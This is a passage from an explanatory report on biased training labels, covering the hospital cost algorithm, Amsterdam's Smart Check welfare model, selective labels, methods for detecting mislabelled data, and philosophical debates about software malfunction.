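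The company had some reason to choose cost, since reducing costs was one aim of these programmes. If that had been the only aim, cost would have been close to the right target. Avoidable costs would have been closer because, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, the programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies and tend to raise other kinds of spending.

Ordinary checks would probably have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The alternative label also has a weakness, because a condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the study were sicker but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the real gap in health was larger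 than the measured one.

### Past investigations in Amsterdam

Every patient in the hospital study had a cost label, whatever their score, but in many other systems a label exists only if an earlier decision-maker selected the person. *How to be fair?* (2024) uses this difference to distinguish the health algorithm, which it classes as label bias, from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which it classes as selection bias. In the Dutch case, the tax authority used a model to choose which families to audit, and the model rated people without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. The government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud and resigned over the scandal in 2021.

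In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Until then caseworkers had done this screening, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and unannounced home visits, so the city hoped to carry out fewer of them and to find errors in a larger share. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and shared several versions of the model with journalists. Smart Check used 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) had found that a model in Rotterdam used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills.

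The weak point was the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports lists three problems with it. Caseworkers might have been more likely to wrongly label foreign applicants "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

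The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group for investigation. In the first tests, staff re-investigated applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Who screened the applications | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
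| First model | Non-Dutch (30% likelier) | Men (14% likelier) |
| Corrected model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women (22% likelier) |

The caseworkers whose investigations supplied the first model's training data wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. The model had the opposite bias, which suggests that it did not simply learn their prejudices. One possible explanation is the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described in police searches. Caseworkers may have sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker suspicion, so more of those investigations found nothing.

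Lighthouse's published figures for the first model fit this account. They imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. But the same figures would appear if investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, or if non-Dutch applicants really had made more errors, perhaps because the forms were in their second language. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and each would need a different correction.

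The direction of the bias depended on how it was measured. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the first model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, a larger share of the Dutch (40%) than of the non-Dutch (33%) had done nothing wrong.

The city corrected the model by reweighting the training cases. Among applicants with a non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to those labeled investigation-worthy and more weight to the rest. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In testing, the difference by nationality almost disappeared. The gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not examined, grew.

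The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. In November the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against the same groups. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it assesses applications better than staff do.

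The excess of flags probably came from how the city chose its training cases. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If cases worth investigating made up 50% of the training data and 7% of real applications, and the two groups were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that a real application was worth investigating. Lighthouse notes that a higher cut-off could have fixed this.

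The return of the bias in the opposite direction is harder to explain. Some of it could be chance, because there were so few applications. The weights chosen to balance one set of applications may also not have suited the next. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which deals with models that face both selective labels and a new population, points out that missing labels can distort the apparent relation between people's features and their outcomes. A correction based on that relation could be wrong for people outside the labeled group.

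Smart Check's labels may have misrecorded the target, since they rested on subjective judgements. The three-way question covers only labels that exist, so it misses another possible source of error in this case. Caseworkers had decided whose applications would get a label, so the model could have gone wrong even if every label from the 3,400 investigations was right.

### The applications nobody checked

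A court that wants to predict who will fail to appear for trial can observe this only for defendants whom judges released. The outcomes that a risk model needs are therefore missing for the defendants whom judges detained. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with this standard example.

The missing outcomes can make it impossible to say how well a system works. Suppose caseworkers investigate 70 out of 1,000 welfare applications and find that 35 of the 70 are incorrect, which is close to Amsterdam's rates. The city's records would be the same whether 1% of the other 930 are incorrect, in which case the caseworkers have caught 79% of all the incorrect applications, or 5% are, in which case they have caught only 43%.

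Some datasets hide the problem by recording missing labels as negative. In the Dutch welfare data behind *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020), a person has a label of 1 if a municipality demanded repayment and 0 otherwise. The zeros therefore include both people who followed the rules and people who broke them but were not caught. This in effect flips some positive labels to negative, at a rate that depends on how closely officials watch each group. If two groups each submit 100 incorrect applications and officials catch 60 in one and 30 in the other, the flip rates are 0.4 and 0.7, and the group under closer watch looks twice as dishonest. A positive label harms the person who gets it here, so the harm falls on the group with the more complete records.

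*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure fairness by comparing groups only among people whose outcomes are recorded, since those people are not typical of everyone the system judges. One alternative is to train a second model to predict the missing labels, but that model learns from the same incomplete records. Another is to compare how often the system selects each group, which requires no outcomes but can't distinguish a biased system from a real difference between the groups.

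Statistical corrections need assumptions about how people were selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people who look alike in the data, and that people of every kind have some chance of being selected. The first assumption fails when a judge or caseworker acts on something not recorded in the file, such as a nervous manner or an inconsistent story. The method can then generally give only a range of possible answers.

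Deploying a model can make the gap in the records permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts has a good outcome. Retraining on those outcomes leaves the model unchanged, however wrong it is about the people it rejects. The final model can be arbitrarily far from the one that complete data would have produced.

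Obermeyer and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties because the hospital had health records for patients with low scores as well as high ones. Extra care might still have improved recipients' health, which would have made the algorithm look worse at predicting illness than it was, but they checked for this and ruled out a large effect. Amsterdam had no equivalent records. Lighthouse describes Smart Check as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel. Only a parallel review could have shown what the model missed, and even that would have compared the model with the caseworkers' opinion.

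A city could get better evidence by investigating a random sample of the applications that nobody flagged. But this would put people through intrusive checks without any reason to suspect them, which Smart Check was supposed to prevent. A review of the paperwork without consequences for applicants, like the one in Amsterdam's first tests, would be gentler but would find less.

Random checks work for welfare applications because an application is correct or incorrect whether or not anyone looks at it. A rejected applicant to St George's had no record as a medical student to check, and the school could have created one only by admitting some of the people it meant to reject. In medicine, it may be impossible to obtain the missing outcome even by changing the decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological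 patients for whom a treatment decision can prevent anyone from ever learning whether they would have recovered. It compares a model's predictions for those patients with experts' guesses, which may share the biases of the treatment decisions.

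## Whether biased labels can be detected after training

No calculation on a classifier's data can prove that the labels are biased, because two populations with different flip rates can produce identical data. Someone investigating a complaint about a classifier often has the trained model and its data but nobody who knows which labels are right. Amsterdam's records, for example, fitted at least three explanations of why its first welfare model wrongly flagged so many non-Dutch applicants, and each explanation called for a different correction. Calculations can still give clues, and some are good enough to show which labels to check first.

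### Ranking pairs of people

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers describe a dataset with a "Data Bias Profile", three numbers they can compute without correct labels. One is the difference between the two groups' shares of the data, and another is the proxy strength from the paper's flipping experiments. The third, the separation difference, is designed to detect label bias.

To compute it, developers train a classifier on part of the dataset and use it to score the rest. Let R(A, B) be how often the classifier scores someone from group A with a positive label above someone from group B with a negative label. If A is the advantaged group, then

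separation difference = ½ × [R(A, A) − R(B, B) + R(A, B) − R(B, A)]

Flipping some of B's positive labels to negative should raise this number. The qualified people whose labels were flipped now count as negatives but score much like B's remaining positives, so R(B, B) falls. If the inputs reveal the group, B's scores also drop, and more of its positives rank below A's negatives.

In the earlier example of two identical groups of 1,000, the separation difference is zero when all the labels are correct. At a flip rate of 0.2 in group B, a classifier that knows the group ranks 88.1% of pairs correctly within A and 83.0% within B. It ranks 93.2% correctly when the positive comes from A and the negative from B, but only 80.0% when the positive comes from B and the negative from A. The separation difference is then 0.09.

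Ceccon and colleagues tested the measure by flipping labels in both the training and test data. The measure rose with the flip rate in nearly every dataset, while the other two numbers stayed roughly flat. The rise was barely noticeable in Compas. Weak proxies can't fully explain this, because Folktables has equally weak proxies and the measure rose there.

A high value doesn't necessarily mean the labels are biased. If group B's true probabilities were 0.72, 0.48 and 0.08, the separation difference would still be 0.09 with every label correct. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that real differences between groups may be impossible to distinguish from bias, and they offer no threshold for a worrying value. Yet they read the profile of married and unmarried people in the original Adult data as a sign of considerable label bias. Married people in that data are far more likely to have high incomes,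 and a difference that large could raise the measure by itself.

The profile may be more useful for choosing a remedy than for finding a cause. Removing the feature most closely correlated with marital status made the Adult model much fairer. Doing the same in Folktables had almost no effect, as expected from its weaker proxies.

### Tracing an error to its training examples

An investigator can also start from particular mistakes and ask which training examples contributed to them. The direct way is to delete one example, retrain and see what changes, but repeating this for every example takes far too long. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. They approximate how the loss on test case k would change if training example j counted slightly more:

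influence of j on k = −gₖᵀ H⁻¹ gⱼ

Here gⱼ and gₖ are gradients, which give the rate at which the loss on each case changes with each of the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained model. A positive score means that extra weight on j would make the model do worse on k. Suppose the model misreads a handwritten 9 as a 4. A similar 9 mislabelled as "4" would tend to get a positive score, and a correctly labelled 9 would tend to get a negative one.

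In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) average these scores over all the test cases that a model gets wrong, then flag the training examples with the highest averages. They tried this on the 4s and 9s from MNIST after relabelling 20% of the training 9s as 4s. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.40% of the correct ones. About 1,190 of the 11,791 labels were wrong, so roughly 96% of the flagged digits were mislabelled.

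The second test used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, with 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs flipped to negative. The flipped scans again tended to have higher scores, but so did many correctly labelled scans. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training examples were flips. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this more than chance would produce, given the 20% flip rate. But if 20% of all labels had been flipped, ten random scans would include three or more flips about a third of the time. Only positive labels were flipped, so the true share was lower and the result is somewhat less likely to be luck. Some of the other harmful scans contained odd patterns or artefacts.

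Part of the decline probably comes from approximating H. For a model with W parameters, H has W² entries, which is too many to handle for a network with 11 million parameters, so Jørgensen and colleagues kept only the diagonal of H for the digits and only the network's last layer for the X-rays.

A more serious limit for label bias is that the investigator needs correct test labels, because the method starts from test cases the model gets wrong. Suppose the test set also contained 9s labelled "4". Whenever the model correctly read one of them as a 9, the investigator would count a mistake, and the mislabelled training digits would seem helpful and the correct ones harmful. The experiments also flipped labels at random within a class, leaving most of that class correct, and did not test errors concentrated in one demographic group.

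### After the model has memorised its labels

A large network that trains for long enough learns to reproduce even its wrong labels, which hides the errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly this happens. One test used the noisiest of several sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In a sample of 5,000 photographs, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The table gives the share that three methods flagged after 2 and after 40 passes through the training data.

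| What the method flags | After 2 passes | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that differ from the model's prediction | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Labels that most of the ten nearest photographs don't share | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Labels that fail Li and colleagues' "label-swap" audit | 38.8% | 28.9% |

In the label-swap audit, the auditor calculates how the network's parameters would have to change to fit each photograph's label better. The auditor keeps the pattern of those changes but discards their size, because memorising a label shrinks the size almost to nothing. The auditor then averages the patterns within each category and, for each photograph, finds the other category whose average is closest to the photograph's pattern. The auditor recomputes the photograph's pattern using that category's label, and flags the original label if the new one fits better.

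On two sets of human labels, the audit found between 31% and 72% of the errors, depending on the dataset and the network, and at least 94% of its flags were correct. That is a good result for an investigator who has only the final model and its training data, which are all the audit needs. A developer who kept an early copy of the model could have done about as well by comparing its predictions with the labels.

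The errors the audit missed were mostly between easily confused categories. In a version with 100 categories, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated categories but only 28% of those between related ones. This matters because biased labels are often plausible mistakes, such as marking a soft-featured man as female. The audit worked even with 58% of the labels wrong, but only when the errors were scattered at random over the other nine categories. When the errors ran in a fixed direction, Li and colleagues changed at most 40% of the labels in any category. They did not test a group whose labels were nearly all wrong, or any demographic group.

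### Reversing one person's result

Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a few bad labels decided the refusal, more than they want to know the dataset's overall error rate. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) search for a few label changes in the training data that would reverse this person's result.

There are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the researchers rank the labels first. One ranking is based on linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, z₁y₁ + … + zₙyₙ, and each weight z depends only on people's features. Labels with larger weights rank higher. In the other ranking, training examples rank higher if they activate the same units in the neural network as the person in question. The researchers average the two rankings, flip the top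 label, retrain the network and check whether the result changes. If it doesn't, they try again with more labels, up to a fixed limit.

The test covered more than 1,100 people from seven datasets. In the four larger datasets, changing at most about 0.1% of the labels reversed the result for between 9% and 22% of the people tested. In Adult, which had 27,132 training examples, changing a single label reversed the result for at least seven of 200 people.

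These reversals show that some results depend on very few labels. They aren't evidence that those labels were wrong, because the search doesn't test whether labels are correct. With any classifier, some people score close to the cut-off, and some of them might get a different result just from retraining with a new random seed. Kim and colleagues held the seed fixed.

The method can also miss people harmed by label bias. In the two-group example, the flipped labels cause the classifier to reject group B's middling candidates. Only 96 of these 200 candidates have a positive label, so five more labels would have to be positive before an optimal classifier accepted them. That is 0.25% of the 2,000 labels, more than twice the limit in Kim and colleagues' larger tests. The more consistent the bias, the more labels an investigator has to change. The search is therefore better for producing a short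 list of labels to check by hand than for showing that a dataset has no label bias.

### Auditing outlines in images

Parikh and colleagues adapted a method called confident learning to the face photographs in which they had trimmed the women's masks. They split the photographs into five parts and predicted the masks in each part with a model trained on the other four. They set the threshold for "face" at the model's average probability of "face" across the points labelled as face, and set the threshold for background the same way. They counted a point as suspect when the model's probability for the opposite label exceeded that label's threshold. To get the suspected error rate, they divided the number of suspect points by the area covered by either the recorded or the predicted mask.

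After the researchers trimmed half of the women's masks, the suspected error rate was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men. The audit also correctly identified the direction of the error, since most suspect points lay where the recorded masks left out part of the face. The researchers then trimmed more masks. In the table below, the middle column uses only the recorded masks, as a real investigator would have to. The last column compares the model with the original masks, which an investigator would not have.

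| Women's masks trimmed | Suspected errors, all faces | Confident disagreement with the original masks, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 18.4% |

When every woman's mask is trimmed, the model learns to draw trimmed masks, so its masks match the labels and the audit finds almost nothing. Splitting the photographs into five parts doesn't help, because every part contains the same error. Parikh and colleagues argue that the audit still works for moderate bias, which they consider the most common case. But the suspected error rates are similar at 25% and 75% bias, so an investigator who sees a rate of about 6% can't tell whether the problem is mild or severe.

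Scoring a model against biased masks can also hide a successful correction. When half of the women's masks were trimmed, the correction that nearly closed the true gap between men and women raised the gap measured on the recorded masks from 11.5 points to 12.0.

The researchers also audited photographs of skin lesions without altering any labels. The suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or the model may have learned too little from those images. The lesions' edges may also be harder for anyone to see on darker skin.

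### Disagreement and agreement can both mislead

The same ambiguity affects any method that looks for labels that disagree with a model's predictions. ImageNet-Hard is a set of 10,980 images that researchers use as a difficult test for classifiers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of its labels are wrong, or 44% after correcting for mistakes by the judges who assessed them. A failure on this test is therefore often due to a wrong label, though more often to a weakness in the model.

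False alarms can fall unevenly too. Models are often less confident about rare categories, so a detector that flags any label in which the model has little confidence will flag those categories most. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes a case in which such a detector flagged every example of the rarer class, although each class contained five wrong labels. Adjusting the model's confidence to match how often it was right fixed the problem in that case. Without this adjustment, an auditor might wrongly change accurate labels for the people least represented in the data.

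A classifier's agreement with a label doesn't show that the label is correct. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, contains placeholder pages that read "image not available online". They belong to none of its 16 categories, but most are labeled "advertisement". Of the 54 in the test set, 43 have that label and 11 have others. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 pages. A detector that looked for disagreement between predictions and labels would flag the 11 pages but miss the other 43, whose labels are also wrong.

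### Evidence from outside the data

Larson and Leach concluded that people had to read the documents. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels and found about 10.5% of them wrong, including 31% of the "letter" labels. Most of the documents mislabeled as letters were memos.

Relabelling assumes the new labellers have a better standard than the old ones. RVL-CDIP had no written label definitions, so Larson and Leach derived their own from the existing labels. They assigned cheques to "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the budget documents they sampled and 3.8% of the invoices. The convention is reasonable, but it means the labels being audited partly determined what counted as an error.

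The new labellers must also not share the original labellers' bias, and hiring different people may not ensure this. A second team looking at the same photographs would probably mark soft-featured men as female again, so the company would learn more by asking the men themselves. Reference labels made by software can have the same problem. In *False Confidence* (2026), a study of neck scans, a model's scores were about 8 points higher on the 100-point Dice scale, and varied much less, against machine-made outlines than against experts' outlines of the same scans. According to the study, the smaller variation is a warning sign that the reference is too close to the model to be an independent check.

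Checking every label is rarely practical, but checking a random sample can greatly narrow the range of possible flip rates. In a large dataset where group B has the same proportions as in the two-group example, the recorded labels alone are compatible with any flip rate from 0 to 0.28. Suppose an expert checks 200 randomly chosen members of group B with negative labels and finds that 27 are qualified. Allowing for sampling error, between about 9% and 18% of the group's negative labels are wrong, which puts the flip rate between roughly 0.14 and 0.25. This assumes that the expert is right and that the group's positive labels are correct. Checking only the labels that a detector flagged would not give such an estimate, because it leaves out the errors the detector missed.

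An estimate from a sample can have errors that its margin of error doesn't cover. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated from 16,000 documents that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, not counting documents that fit several categories. In the full review, the figure for the same part of the data was 9.0%, a difference about twice the margin of error. Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers notice some patterns only after seeing many documents.

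The checker should also record who the errors affect, since an error rate alone can hide a pattern. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The remote jobs the model missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught, and this pattern accounted for roughly two thirds of the bias in the resulting estimate. Checking a small sample by hand can reveal such a pattern if the text of the advertisement contains the right answer, but an applicant's file rarely shows whether the applicant would have succeeded.

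An investigator can check some labels against later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient became ill. As a related precaution, Ceccon and colleagues recommend collecting several possible target labels and comparing them before choosing one. Comparing medical costs with chronic conditions exposed the bias in the hospital algorithm. Such comparisons work if the second measure doesn't share the first one's bias, and if the earlier decision neither hid nor changed the outcome. A bank that compares its old credit ratings with repayments learns nothing about the people it turned away. If it also charged one group higher interest because of their ratings, the ratings may have caused some of that group's defaults.

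## Philosophical arguments about which part of the system failed

Even when a hand check shows that many of a classifier's training labels are wrong, people can disagree about what failed. The company that built a face classifier might blame the workers who labelled the photographs. The workers might blame their instructions, and an engineer might point out that every program ran exactly as written. Philosophers of computing have long argued about cases like this, mostly involving ordinary software.

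### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Much of this debate goes back to Turing (1950), who was answering the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought the claim confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning comes from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An error of conclusion can arise only when people attach a meaning to the output. If a machine types "0 = 1" and its readers take this as an equation, the machine has reached a false conclusion, even if all its parts work.

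Turing's more realistic example was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from observed cases. He expected this method to produce wrong conclusions occasionally. Elsewhere in the paper he mentions that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion fits learned classifiers well, because they also generalise from cases. A face classifier that outputs "female" for a soft-featured man makes an error of conclusion, not of functioning. Later philosophers often restate the distinction as one between hardware faults and design errors, which changes its meaning, because an inductive method can reach a false conclusion even if nobody designed it badly. If every error of conclusion were a design error, a designer would be to blame even for the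 loan applicants whom the best possible classifier gets wrong.

### A level for every fault

*Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) expanded Turing's distinction into a longer list by treating a computing system as a stack of levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version with six levels: the intention of the people who want the system, the specification, the algorithm, the program in a language such as Python, the machine code and the physical execution. Each level sets the standard for the one below it, so a specification is right if it expresses the intention, an algorithm is right if it meets the specification, and so on down to the hardware.

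The table applies their four kinds of error to the app that filters nuisance calls.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Requirements contradict each other | The app must block all call centres but let through the user's bank, which uses one |
| Failure | One level falls short of what the level above requires | The specification leaves out updating the list, so new call centres get through |
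| Slip | The code breaks a rule of the programming language | The programmer uses a variable before giving it a value |
| Operational malfunction | The hardware breaks down | A faulty memory chip changes a digit in a stored number |

The intention is a level above the specification, so a system can be at fault even when its program meets the specification perfectly. This matters when a classifier has accurately learned biased labels.

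### Can software malfunction?

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue that software cannot malfunction, except in a loose sense. They distinguish "dysfunction", in which a product does its job badly or not at all, from "misfunction", in which it does its job but also causes harm. A starter motor with missing teeth dysfunctions, because it starts the engine less reliably than other motors of its type. A camera that takes good pictures but overheats in the user's hand misfunctions.

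Both judgements involve a comparison. The worn motor is defective compared with normal motors. A squealing car misfunctions because other cars run quietly. Exhaust fumes don't count as a misfunction as long as drivers can't get a comparable car that doesn't produce them.

Applied to software, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A copy of a program malfunctions only if it does worse than normal copies of the same program.
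2. All copies contain the same instructions, so if one does worse than the rest, the cause is the hardware it runs on.
3. If every copy goes wrong in the same way, there is no normal copy to compare it with, and the cause is the design.
4. So every apparent malfunction of software is really a hardware fault or a design error.

Floridi and colleagues' example of a fault in every copy is a 2008 update to the game EVE Online. The update used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would no longer start. They trace this to the engineers who chose the name. Similarly, a programmer who means to multiply x and y but writes x + y has produced a program that adds correctly. If the error comes from a faulty compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, the same argument applies to the compiler.

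They do allow comparisons between products. A word processor that restarts whenever someone indents a line can misfunction relative to a rival that doesn't, and a badly designed camera can dysfunction relative to cameras in general. But they trace these differences to design or specification too.

Every copy of the face classifier outputs "female" for the soft-featured man, so on this argument the fault must be in the design. That is plausible, but "design" now covers much more than a single choice like the programmer's plus sign, which fixed every result. The answer for this man's photograph came from many workers' judgements and an automatic search for a function that fitted them, and nobody at the company chose it. An investigator can learn more by comparing the product with a rival. Researchers built such a rival to the hospital algorithm when they retrained it on chronic conditions instead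 of costs. Only the label differed, so they could see how much of the disparity it had caused.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, object that the argument depends on two assumptions. One is "complete control", the idea that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. The other is "self-containedness", the idea that software is a unit that works independently of its surroundings. They reply that software is now too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that many people and other programs have a part in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. de Haas and Houkes conclude that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have foreseen it.

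The point about complexity is the weaker of their two replies, because a bug that nobody can find may still be a design error. The face classifier illustrates the point about surroundings. The same file would make almost no errors of this kind on a photo collection without soft-featured men and many on a collection full of them, with no change to the program or the hardware. A defender of the original argument could answer that a good designer would have foreseen the second collection, but that answer makes "design error" mean little more than anything the designer failed to foresee.

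Buda and colleagues accept that the two assumptions are out of date but object that de Haas and Houkes still end up blaming engineers, only different ones. In the EVE Online case, the blame passes to Windows engineers for not refusing a harmful request to delete a file.

### Computing the wrong answer correctly

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, denies that any kind of error is distinctively computational. On the theory he adopts, a system computes by transforming inputs into outputs according to a rule, and its physical structure determines the rule. The machine has no access to its designer's intentions. If a programmer gives it bad instructions, it carries them out correctly and the fault is the programmer's. Dewhurst quotes the computer scientists' saying "garbage in, garbage out".

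Hardware faults are a harder case for this view. A component that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 may change in sensitivity, so that it outputs 1 when either input is 1. Dewhurst agrees that the component has malfunctioned but denies that it miscomputes, because it follows its new rule perfectly. If it catches fire instead, it doesn't miscompute either, because it has stopped computing.

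In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) keeps the concept of miscomputation by separating what a system computes from what it should compute. To miscompute, a system must compute something and violate a norm in doing so. A system with a dead battery doesn't miscompute because it computes nothing. For Tucker, the altered component computes "either" when it should compute "both". Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so much of the disagreement is about terminology. He still has a practical reason to avoid the word, because programming errors, manufacturing defects and broken parts need different repairs.

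On Dewhurst's view, the face classifier computes correctly when it outputs "female" for the man. But a classifier that output "female" for everybody would also compute correctly, so this doesn't help us choose between classifiers. He allows that if computing means manipulating symbols that represent something, as some theories hold, an output that misrepresents the world might be a miscomputation. But he mainly has in mind misrepresentations caused by a hardware fault, and the face classifier has no such fault.

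Tucker's distinction is more useful here. Anyone can run the classifier to find out what it computes, but what it should compute depends on a norm, and it is unclear who set that norm.

### Where a learned model gets its function

Buda and colleagues extend the theory of levels to machine learning. Developers of ordinary software find out what a system should do by surveying customers and showing them prototypes, then write down the requirements. Buda and colleagues suggest that training is like an automatic version of this process. Developers supply examples, and training returns a function that nobody wrote down.

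Developers who dislike the result usually add, remove, relabel or reweight examples and train again, rather than edit the function itself. Buda and colleagues discuss this practice as a shift from "coding" to "curing". Amsterdam's officials, for example, reweighted past investigations to change whom their welfare model flagged. The behaviour of such a model can depend more on how people prepared the data than on the training code. Buda and colleagues therefore argue against assessing a learned model apart from the training sample and procedure that produced it.

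They sort the errors of the whole system into three groups:

- **Design errors** arise in the training sample or the training procedure. A developer might, for example, combine a loss that requires probabilities with a model that can output numbers above 1.
- **Prediction errors** occur when the learned model's output differs from the true answer.
- **Justification errors** occur when the model relies on a bad reason, even if its answer is right. One classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because many of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

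The same fault can be a prediction error or a design error, depending on which system one is assessing. Buda and colleagues give the example of a model that converts words into numbers for another system to learn from. A fault in its output is a prediction error for that model and a design error for the system trained on it. Similarly, if GPT-5.2 is labelling training data and wrongly marks a comment as hostile, that is a prediction error for GPT-5.2 and a design error for any classifier that learns from the label.

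Prediction and justification errors can also have the same cause. A classifier that has learned to treat soft features as a sign that someone is female is right about most soft-featured women and wrong about soft-featured men, for the same bad reason. A tester who counts only wrong answers will miss the problem if the test photographs include no soft-featured men.

Buda and colleagues call prediction errors inevitable and give several reasons. One is the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all classification methods do equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible datasets. But most of those datasets contain no pattern to learn, so the theorem has little bearing on any real task. A better reason is that unrecorded factors affect most outcomes, so even a classifier with all the true probabilities would make some errors. This reason does not apply to errors that better labels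 would have prevented.

Their claim that a learned model has no functional specification also needs qualifying. A company can set a statistical requirement, such as an error rate below 5% for every group. It can also define the right answer for each photograph, for example as the gender the person would state if asked. That rule gives a definite answer for the soft-featured man, but it is not a specification in terms of the model's inputs, because no program can determine the answer from the pixels.

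### Three verdicts on the face classifier

The philosopher Raymond Turner writes that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this test to distinguish a specification from a description. Training labels have this authority during training, because the procedure adjusts the model to fit them. They lose it when an auditor finds a man marked as female and the company corrects the label. The labels are therefore a specification for the training procedure but only a description of people for the company, which is why people can reach opposite verdicts on the face classifier.

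The verdict also depends on what was wrong with the training data. In Buda and colleagues' version of the example, the photographs show only masculine-looking men and feminine-looking women, while in the version with biased labels, the photographs include soft-featured men whom the workers marked as female.

| What the system is supposed to do | No such men in the photographs | Such men mislabelled |
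|---|---|---|
| Reproduce these labels | No label settles his case | "Female" is right |
| Classify people correctly | "Female" is wrong because the sample was too narrow | "Female" is wrong because the labels were |

A classifier that has never seen such men is like Turing's English children. Buda and colleagues point out that several models can score equally well on a test but classify individual cases differently. One might output "male" for this man and another "female", and the labels would give no reason to prefer either. Buda and colleagues still count "male" as the output that departs from the sample, because the sample associates his features with women.

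When workers have mislabelled such men, there are three verdicts to consider.

**The specification failed.** If the company asked its developers to reproduce these workers' labels, the developers succeeded, and the fault lies in the request, because the company wanted a classifier that could tell men from women. In Fresco and Primiero's terms, this is a failure at the level of the specification. St George's is a similar case, because Dr Franglen set out to match the selection panel's decisions and largely did.

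**The training failed.** If the task was to classify people correctly, the specification was brief but sound, and the labels were evidence about the people in the photographs. Using bad evidence is a failure of training, if "training" includes collecting and checking the data. The training program itself still worked. This conclusion fits Buda and colleagues' view that a fault in the training sample is a design error in the whole system.

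**Both failed.** This conclusion is right when there are two mistakes and correcting either would leave the other. If the company told workers to judge by looks, and some of them also rushed, better instructions would not have stopped the rushing. People who say both failed often count one mistake twice, as a bad specification and as bad data.

Buda and colleagues count the training sample as part of the system, with good reason, since the learned model has no function without it. One could also say that no part of the system failed, but only by excluding the training sample.

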